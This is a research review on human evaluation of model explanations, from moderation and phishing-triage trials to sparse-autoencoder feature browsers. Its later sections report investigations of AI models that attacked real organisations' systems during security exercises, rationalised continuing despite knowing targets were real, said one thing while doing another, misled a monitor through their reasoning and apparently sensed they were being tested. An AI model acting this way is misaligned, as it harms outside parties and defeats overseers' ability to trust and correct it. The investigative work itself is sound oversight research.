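The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Individual moderators scored between 73% and 92% without explanations, but 90% of the posts broke the policy, so always answering "violation" would have scored 90%. Calabrese and colleagues also warn that they marked the professionals against crowdworkers' labels, whereas platforms normally treat professionals' decisions as the standard.

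The explanations were also better than current software could have produced. People wrote the correct ones, and the best available model for the task had an F1 score of only 53%. The study therefore shows that explanations can save time when they are mostly correct and well formatted. They might not save any time if the filter highlighted the wrong phrase in half of cases.

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations, and about 60% had used them consistently, compared with 8% for the generic ones. A feature label could resemble either kind. "Threat of violence" on its own is close to a policy heading, which most of these moderators consulted only when in doubt. The same label shown with the words that activated the feature is closer to a structured explanation, though the study did not test such labels.

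### Written reasons, right and wrong

Some posts are hard to judge because the prejudice is only implied. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested short written explanations of the stereotype behind such a post, or of why an aggressive-sounding post was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 454 crowdworkers to four groups. The first saw no explanation, the second saw only the name of the group that the post supposedly targeted, the third saw explanations written by the researchers, and the fourth saw explanations written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model.

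Everyone judged the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but weren't. The researchers chose the 20 hard posts from those a toxicity classifier had got wrong.

With the researchers' explanations, accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts, 7.7 on the deceptively harmless ones and 4.7 overall. GPT-3.5's explanations helped less, apparently because many were wrong. The table shows how often the explanations were correct and how often the people reading them judged the posts correctly.

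| Posts | GPT-3.5's explanations | People reading them | People reading the researchers' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60.0% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Deceptively harmless | 90.0% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 2.4 points, but this is hard to reconcile with the table. If the researchers' explanations added 7.2 points to reach 64.1%, people without explanations must have scored about 57%, slightly more than people who read GPT-3.5's explanations. The two sets of figures may use different scoring. Either way, GPT-3.5's explanations did little to improve accuracy on the posts where moderators most needed help.

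A wrong explanation can make people's judgements less accurate. GPT-3.5 explained one implicitly toxic post as harmless, and 39.8% of people who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. This is overreliance, since the explanation was the only extra information the first group had. For another post, which stereotyped transgender people, GPT-3.5's explanation was correct and raised accuracy by 20.5 points.

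People didn't seem to notice the difference in quality. Of those who read GPT-3.5's explanations, 77% said they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% for the researchers' explanations. A company that relied on this survey question would have concluded that the two sets of explanations were equally good.

The group that saw only the name of the target is the closest match to moderators who see only a feature label. These participants saw one or two words, such as the name of a minority, but took about four seconds longer per post than people with no explanation, whose median was 10.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to extra thought, since reading two words doesn't take four seconds, but it didn't lead to better decisions. In this group, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% in each group that saw a full explanation. Moderators who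 see a label such as "mentions of Jewish people" might likewise know that the group matters without being told why.

Full explanations added four to five seconds per post in the study by Zhang and colleagues, while Snapchat's moderators became faster. Snapchat's explanations pointed to words that the moderators were about to read anyway, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted theirs to make people think for longer. The participants in the Zhang study were also crowdworkers with brief training, and they judged posts chosen for their difficulty.

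### Who bears the cost

Nguyen and colleagues studied whether explanations affect moderators differently when the abuse they review targets people like them. They recruited 283 crowdworkers, some Asian and some not, to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate speech, half of them wrongly.

One group saw only the tweets. Another saw the words that most influenced the classifier, highlighted using LIME. The third saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier would not have flagged. The researchers wrote the counterfactuals themselves because software produced poor ones.

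The paper reports that neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over having no explanation. Average accuracy was 47.6% with highlighted words and 46.5% with counterfactuals. The paper does report a significant difference between the two kinds, with an effect size of 0.34 standard deviations, but the averages and the spread of the scores imply about 0.10. One of the averages may be a misprint. Half the tweets were hateful, so scores below 50% suggest that the tweets were very hard to judge, or that participants disagreed with the two students who had labelled them.

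The emotional effects were clearer. Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task. The combined score for these feelings rose by 3.4 points with no explanation but only 1.7 with highlighted words, perhaps because people could look at a few words without reading the whole tweet. With counterfactuals, it rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for others.

Asian participants who saw counterfactuals also finished faster, in 257 seconds on average compared with 349. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a platform that measured only speed would have a reason to send anti-Asian abuse to Asian moderators, who would suffer distress as a result. The evidence for the difference in distress is weak, because the p-value was 0.045 and there were many comparisons. But it is still a good reason to record how explanations affect the people who read them, as well as those people's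 decisions.

### Names from a sparse autoencoder

The closest test of how SAE-derived names affect human moderation decisions is a preregistered experiment in *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026). In it, 232 crowdworkers judged whether conversations between people and a chatbot were toxic. Each participant judged 28 conversations, seven under each of four conditions.

In all four conditions, participants saw the conversation and a recommendation, which was the judgement of one demographic group of annotators. The correct answer was the majority view of all annotators. In the first condition, participants saw only the conversation and the recommendation. The second added signals from HypotheSAEs, which uses an SAE to find features of a text that predict an outcome and has a language model describe them in words. The third added signals from ComplLLM, the team's own method. The fourth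 added the prediction of a language model trained for the task, without an explanation.

| What participants saw as well | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| Signals from HypotheSAEs | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| Signals from ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |
| A model's prediction | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |

The SAE-derived signals didn't help. Readable names can't be what made the difference, because ComplLLM's signals were also short descriptions in plain language. The methods differ in how they choose what to show. HypotheSAEs looks for anything that predicts the right answer, while ComplLLM looks for what the recommendation has missed. With $A$ again standing for the best achievable accuracy, $Z$ for the recommendation and $S$ for the set of signals, ComplLLM tries to maximise

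$$A(Z, S) - A(Z)$$

The team first estimated from past cases how each combination of signals and recommendation relates to the right answer. They then trained a language model to report the smallest set of signals that would improve the decision, or nothing if none would.

The same reasoning applies to a list of named features. Suppose a filter flags a post as a threat, and its "threat of violence" feature is active. The label may be accurate, but the moderator already knows from the flag that the filter classified the post as a threat. A feature labelled "quoting another person" would be more useful, because the writer might be quoting the threat to condemn it, and the filter might not have accounted for that. An interface that lists the strongest features first will tend to show the moderator the threat feature.

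Participants relied too little on the model's bare predictions. Guo and colleagues calculated that these predictions contained more useful information than any of the signals, but participants who saw them did no better than those who saw nothing extra. People may need a reason to change their minds, even when the model is good.

The experiment provides limited evidence about white-box audits. HypotheSAEs describes patterns in a labelled collection of texts, and Kerrigan and colleagues point out that it isn't designed to analyse a classifier's behaviour. The participants were also deciding whether conversations were toxic, not looking for faults in a filter. However, the experiment does show that SAE-derived descriptions can predict the right answer across a dataset without helping people to find it.

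### What security analysts ask for

Security researchers have proposed many explanation tools but seldom test them on people. Nadeem and colleagues surveyed 75 studies and found that 58% were meant to help the people who use a security model, such as analysts handling alerts. Only 14% of cases included user studies. Nadeem and colleagues also warn against giving everyone the same explanation. An analyst wants to know whether a file is dangerous, while the model's designer, who usually knows far more about machine learning, wants to know whether the model relies on sound evidence.

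In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) interviewed four security experts about explanations from several input attribution methods. One expert, who had more than ten years' experience, examined explanations for an alert about a computer's event log. About half the methods gave the most weight to a routine event that the expert thought should not have appeared in the explanations at all. The expert wanted a measure of confidence for each method's ranking, since there was no other way to choose between the methods.

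Another expert reviewed explanations for a detector of malicious PDF files that was 99.6% accurate. They said they would use only the methods that ranked the position of images in the file as the top property. They also asked for real examples in which a highlighted property had been useful, and for a reason in words. Two experts on manipulated images were critical too, and one said the explanations needed validating before anyone used them to make decisions. All four experts thought current methods failed to give meaningful explanations for real work.

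These requests are reasonable, and a tool for browsing named features could meet some of them by showing a sentence-length label, the examples behind it and a score for the label's accuracy. But the malware expert's method of discarding explanations that don't match expert knowledge would be risky in an audit. It makes sense if the detector works as an expert would, but if the detector has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation will look wrong and the expert will discard it for a more plausible one.

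### Planted mistakes in a phishing queue

The largest recent trial with working analysts, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), included mistakes for them to catch. It tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was evaluating its own tool.

The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups, each of which classified 25 emails as malicious or not. A control group of 52 worked without the AI agent. An "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email, could open a short file with its reasons, and knew roughly how often its verdicts were right. The emails that the agent had classified as malicious came first. The remaining 59 analysts saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent was involved.

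The agent had classified all of the original emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and supplying plausible reasons for the new ones. In each analyst's queue, the agent had supposedly marked one malicious email as harmless and one harmless email as malicious.

| Emails | Result measured | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | analyst also right | 88% | 82% |
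| Harmless, agent right | analyst also right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | analyst also wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | analyst also wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, about 26 of the 56 analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with about nine of the 52 in the control group. This is strong evidence of overreliance. There was no clear sign of overreliance when the agent wrongly called an email malicious, because the six-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

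Each queue had 20 emails that the agent cleared, 19 of them correctly. Analysts with the agent did much better on the 19 harmless emails but much worse on the one it wrongly cleared. Overall accuracy would have hidden this decline, since the percentages in the table imply that analysts classified about 84% of the 20 emails correctly with the agent and 66% without it. They also showed some underreliance, since accepting all 20 verdicts would have given them 95% accuracy.

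Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails that the agent clears, because reviewing them takes time and seldom changes the outcome. With the real mix of emails in the company's sample, this workflow let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that improvement came from shortening the queue, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons. Skipping the cleared emails may be sensible for a busy security team, but someone checking the agent itself would find its missed attacks among them. In the trial's queues, the agent cleared one in five malicious emails.

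The trial doesn't show how much the written reasons contributed. Unlike the control group, the aware group saw verdicts, reasons, accuracy figures and a sorted queue, and any of these could have made analysts less careful with the later emails. To isolate the effect of the reasons, a trial would need a group that saw the verdicts without the reasons. A company that adds feature labels to its alerts should run that comparison and deliberately include some wrong alerts.

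Other tests with practitioners are scarce. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared written reasons, confidence displays, counterfactuals and combinations of these in a controlled study of security practitioners. The style of explanation affected their accuracy, their mental effort and how well their trust matched the system's reliability. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethical approval.

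### Shorter lists for intrusion alerts

An explanation can also fail by including too much. ContextBuddy, an assistant for people who investigate intrusion alerts, selects which measurements of the network traffic to show for each alert. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) trained it on the choices of simulated analysts because they had no records from real ones.

The researchers then tested ContextBuddy on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions: with all the measurements, with only those ContextBuddy had selected, and with the selected ones plus the option of switching to the full set. In all three conditions, charts showed how each measurement counted for or against each type of attack. The charts included no recommendation, so that people would not simply accept the software's answer.

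| | All measurements | Selected only | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Confidence in own answer | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Trust in explanations, average rating | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

People who saw the shorter list were more accurate and 24% faster, but they trusted the explanations slightly less. The fall in trust is too small to mean much by itself, but anyone who measured only trust would have missed the gains in accuracy and speed.

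Participants gave 45 right answers out of 52 with the shorter list of measurements, compared with 34 with the full list. Seven of the 11 extra right answers came from one kind of alert, which the researchers had chosen because the software tended to mistake it for an attack. Seven of the 13 participants classified this alert correctly with the shorter list, but none did with the full list or when they were free to switch between the two. The switching condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed, but participants also said that the two lists sometimes suggested different answers and left them unsure.

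The study can't show whether explanations help, because every condition included them. Beginners did better with fewer measurements. Experienced analysts might do better with the full set, but Singh and colleagues leave tests with such analysts to future work. They also cite research in which delaying a recommendation reduced overreliance but could lead experienced analysts to distrust good advice.

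This matters for named features because an SAE can produce a long list of them even for a short comment. A shorter list might help a moderator, but whoever shortens it also decides which faults the moderator can see. If ContextBuddy left out the only measurement that revealed a shortcut, its users would work faster and feel more confident, but they couldn't find the shortcut.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

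Moderators and analysts mostly judge one item at a time, but an auditor has to judge the model. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people notice a model's shortcut when nobody has told them what it is.

They trained image classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. Before training some of them, they added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. After training, they added the cues to images of other classes. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue made it switch to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

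The team first compared the explanations without users. Four attribution methods produced maps of the pixels that mattered most. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the maps from a faulty classifier mostly picked it out. Their similarity to an ideal map, with only the tag highlighted, was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from sound classifiers, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks.

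Concept scores from TCAV raised fewer false alarms. They revealed a classifier's dependence on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for that concept. When the researchers tested only other concepts, such as medical ones, the faulty and sound classifiers looked the same. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

In the user study, 200 people assessed dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw attribution maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or predictions with no explanation. They then rated how likely they would be to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

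| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only groups that had been warned and given TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty classifier, and only when the shortcut was visible. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but are not effective for finding an unknown one. Casper and colleagues' trial of planted backdoors didn't test this harder task, because participants chose from options that always included the right answer.

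The ratings can be read as slightly more favourable to explanations. Even without a warning, people who saw attribution maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty classifier one point below the sound one, while people with no explanation rated them equally. The warning lowered both ratings in the TCAV group by a point, so the gap between the classifiers stayed the same. The warning may have made people more suspicious of both classifiers instead of better at telling them apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but explanations that widen the gap would be more useful to an auditor.

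An SAE might produce a "hospital tag" feature without anyone proposing it, but the auditor would still have to recognise that a hospital tag should not affect an estimate of age. Participants who weren't warned had trouble recognising this even when the relevant pixels were highlighted, and a feature label wouldn't remove the difficulty. All these results come from image classifiers, so a suspicious phrase in a moderation filter might be easier or harder to spot.

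### Software that notices what people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain evidence of unknown shortcuts that people fail to see. They also object that Adebayo and colleagues measured each kind of explanation on a different scale, which makes it hard to compare the methods or to tell when one has failed completely.

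In one study, researchers used software instead of people to read the explanations. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound classifiers on simple images of shapes. They then trained another classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. They trained it on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each, so guessing would be right half the time.

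| Explanation | Small square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |

The software did better than guessing every time. Given influential training images, it was right 71% to 86% of the time even on images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unaffected class, which would offer a person the fewest clues. The same kind of explanation had not helped Adebayo's participants. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain useful information that people cannot perceive.

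This shows that the explanations contain some information, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find unknown shortcuts. The software was trained on 140 models labelled faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all had the same shortcut as those in the test. An auditor who could supply such examples would already know what to look for. The method is more practical for checking a specific suspicion. If an auditor suspected that formatting raised a toxicity filter's scores, they could train some small filters with that fault and some without, then train software to tell them apart by their feature activations. They would still have to show that what the software learned from the small filters also applies to the real one.

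### A browser for a classifier's mistakes

Kerrigan and colleagues built the tool SAEfarer around the error rankings described earlier. It is closer to what an auditor of a text filter would want, because it starts with the classifier's mistakes.

For each feature, the user can read the passages that activate it most strongly, see how the classifier sorted all the activating texts, and check how the classifier's predictions vary with activation strength. The user can also type in a new sentence to see whether the feature responds. Testing new sentences is useful because the strongest examples can mislead. One feature's top examples were all about the Space Shuttle, but it also responded, more weakly, to a sentence about people being "shuttled" between places.

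The ranking can produce false leads, especially for rare features. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of all texts wrong, and 1,000 of its features each activate on only 20 texts. Even if none of these features were related to the errors, about 16 would have an error rate of 20% or more by chance. They would appear near the top of the list, and a user could probably invent an explanation for each. SAEfarer shows how often each feature activates and lets users filter the list, so a careful user can exclude the rarest features, but this would also hide a rare but real fault.

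Kerrigan and colleagues tested the tool with five doctoral students who worked on interpretability and already knew about SAEs. After a tutorial and some practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring the news-topic classifier. They rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average, which counts as "good" on the standard scale, and generally found the error rankings clear and helpful.

Their complaints are more useful for judging how the tool would work in an audit. Some students found features with high error rates where the errors seemed reasonable, but the tool showed only a snippet of each text, so they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong. Others found features that made no sense to them, or that didn't respond to new sentences as expected. One said that the quality of the SAE would limit the tool. Most wanted to start with a single text and see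 every feature active on it, which is how a moderator handling an appeal would need to work.

The pilot didn't measure whether the students found any faults. The classifier had no planted shortcut, and nobody did the same task without the tool. In a more informative trial, researchers would plant several shortcuts in a text classifier and give half of the participants SAEfarer and the other half a plain list of misclassified texts with a box for testing new ones. They would count how many planted shortcuts each group found and how many false ones it reported.

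## How has internal evidence been weighed in real investigations?

Investigators of a real incident have no planted answer to check their findings against, so they must decide how far to trust each kind of evidence. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, after four of its language models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

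Anthropic was examining its own models, and nobody can directly observe what a language model believes. Its reports therefore show how one developer ranked its evidence, but not how often it interpreted activations correctly.

### Taking the model at its word

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, six days after it identified the first three incidents. The investigation drew on the models' written reasoning, the text a model produces before each action. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic described it as believing this. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends).

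Anthropic changed its mind six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now thought that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model carry on, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed from its statements alone.

Investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing separate copies of the model each output from the incident without the preceding context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as probably real, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly done so for about 1%. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but the context changed its interpretation.

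The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers soon after it committed to its most harmful plan, but in almost none by the time it carried out the plan. In another comparison, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note. Because the answers varied this much with timing and audience, they are poor evidence that the model had a settled belief.

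### Rerunning the model with edited evidence

In resampling, investigators restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, edit the evidence it was given, and count how often it takes the same action. This is a behavioural test, much like deleting the asterisks from the theatre comment. But a language model can act differently each time, so each version needs many runs.

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it thought its surroundings were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it less likely to do so. Anthropic reran the episode with such evidence added just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

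This is good evidence that the stated belief did not explain the behaviour, but it isn't conclusive. A model that writes "this might be real" may still treat a simulation as far more likely. When the investigators inserted a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So whether the target was real did affect what the model did. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless because the model went ahead despite doubt that should have stopped it.

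Resampling also changed the assessment of an internal research model, the newest of the three. In July, the company had found it encouraging that this model stopped by itself after recognising a real business. When investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the business's name with a fictitious one, so the name did matter, but the original outcome had probably been lucky.

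Claude Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company, so the investigators tested whether permission mattered more. The model acted against the target in 69% of unedited reruns and in 67% of reruns with an added record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of those actions only read data. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The transcript alone would not have shown which of these facts the model's behaviour depended on.

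Reruns have their own bias because they start after the model has already done a lot. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Some of the bad behaviour in reruns may therefore occur because the model is continuing what it was doing in the original transcript.

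Anthropic nevertheless trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and activation readings, which are more sensitive to technical choices. This ranking is reasonable as a measure of how easy the evidence is to interpret, but questionable as a guide to how much it should change an investigator's mind. The written reasoning had led to the July account, and resampling did much to overturn it. The reasoning also misled one of the company's monitors, a language model that flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

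### Turning an activation into text

Most of the activation readings came from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. Each one consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error between the original and the copy:

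$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Here $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ is the reconstructor. If the description omits something the activation encodes, the reconstructor will usually make a larger error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better copies of the activation. The trained autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

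As with an SAE, the reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true. The two copies could even use the descriptions as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

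The way training begins creates a subtler problem. The verbaliser produced nonsense without initial preparation, so the team first trained it on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had been instructed to imagine what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". The verbaliser therefore began by imitating guesses about a model's thoughts, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. A description that reads like a thought is weaker evidence than it seems, because the verbaliser learned to write that way.

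Because a verbaliser writes a new description each time, an auditor has to check each important claim separately.

### Checking the readings on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the eventual language appeared in the descriptions well before the model began writing in it, while other foreign languages almost never appeared. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

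The readings led the team to suspect that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is the strongest of the cases because the team had predicted what the confirming evidence would look like, and it came from outside the model's activations. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the fault.

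In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. They also mentioned deception, which an auditor could easily have taken as a sign that the model planned to mislead the user. But these mentions appeared only at the reported answer, not before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy.

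As a second check on this account, the researchers used attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how SAE features affect an output. A feature for "ends in 91", from the model's own calculation, had a larger estimated effect than one for "ends in 92", from the calculator. These named features supported the claim about the calculation but did not show whether the model intended to deceive. Both methods also rely on the same network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the discovery of the faulty training data.

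The hardest claim to check was that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. For each transcript, Anthropic's team read descriptions of the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding met this criterion, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The same was true of 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations.

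The researchers could not look up whether the model truly believed it was being tested, so they changed things that ought to affect that belief. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, and the measured awareness was equal or lower every time, though several differences were within the noise. They also found that adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the measure, and subtracting it lowered the measure. This second check shows only that the autoencoder can detect a signal the researchers put there, not that the original readings were right.

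The percentages can also overstate or understate awareness. A description such as "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, although a model can recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that it is being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

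Researchers can also test a description of a model's activations by changing those activations. In one experiment, the prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random direction. This is good evidence that the description captured something the answer depended on, although the original behaviour was fragile and apparently did not occur through Anthropic's public interface.

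### Details that were never there

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false details. One included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text being described. Another named a specific chronicle of Korea's Joseon dynasty, but the text was about Korean historical records and never mentioned that chronicle. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

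The descriptions' claims about a text's general theme were true more often than their claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and looks for independent confirmation.

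These patterns come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Investigators mostly want to know about the model's reasoning, and they have nothing to check those claims against. Repetition may be a worse guide to accuracy there, because a verbaliser that tends to describe models as scheming could make the same mistake at every token.

The method is also impractical to apply to every activation in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, because it generates hundreds of tokens about each one. Investigators of a long incident therefore have to choose which parts to read.

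### A result with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often the method worked on the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that an investigator agent without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The team had trained an SAE on the same kind of general text, and its features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

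This is a clear gain over named features, but the agent still failed in more than five runs out of six. The set-up also helped the agent, because the researchers extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals and read the layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept. Reward models never came up in the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer. When the agent could search the documents used to teach the model about the biases, searching worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing.

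### What the readings added to the incident assessment

In the September assessment, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders together with the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a particular word in ordinary text. Like a named feature, each template lens direction has a name, but the name is that word rather than a description written by a language model.

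The company says the results "weakly" suggest a gap between Mythos 5's statements and its internal state, and are inconclusive on their own. When the model described its surroundings as simulated, the template lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. This difference is small, even if it does reflect doubt.

The autoencoder result was more striking. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation during 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. One description mentioned that a "real" payment page had loaded. But "real" might just mean that the page worked, and the assessment gives no comparable figure for exercises that really were simulated. If the same signal appeared in 19% of those, it would not be evidence of hidden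 doubt.

The investigators also looked for signs of rationalisation, where the model invents reasons to continue. They counted a signal only if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five readings. It appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might merely summarise the text.

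For the internal research model, the company made a useful comparison between two groups of answers. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. It did not reliably appear in answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. How much this difference shows depends on the size of the second group. The question that produced the 210 answers produced at most 15 others in which the model could have stopped. If the comparison used only those, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signal in them even if the signal were equally common in both groups.

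None of these readings would have justified changing the July account. They are consistent with the resampling and the contradictory answers, and Anthropic uses them as corroboration. The company also acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

### The same question in a British investigation

A separate incident in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raised the same question about what Mythos 5 knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute ran its own investigation but shared findings with Anthropic throughout.

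*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared what the model said with what it did, using only its text and actions. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The investigators added facts to that summary indicating that the person the model was about to target was real and unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

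After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said that continuing would be harmful and outside the exercise. Even after 16, it still continued in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. These results are much stronger evidence of a gap between the model's statements and its behaviour than the activation readings, and they did not require interpreting the model's internals.

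The gap between what the models said and what they did depended on what the investigators asked. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the investigators asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

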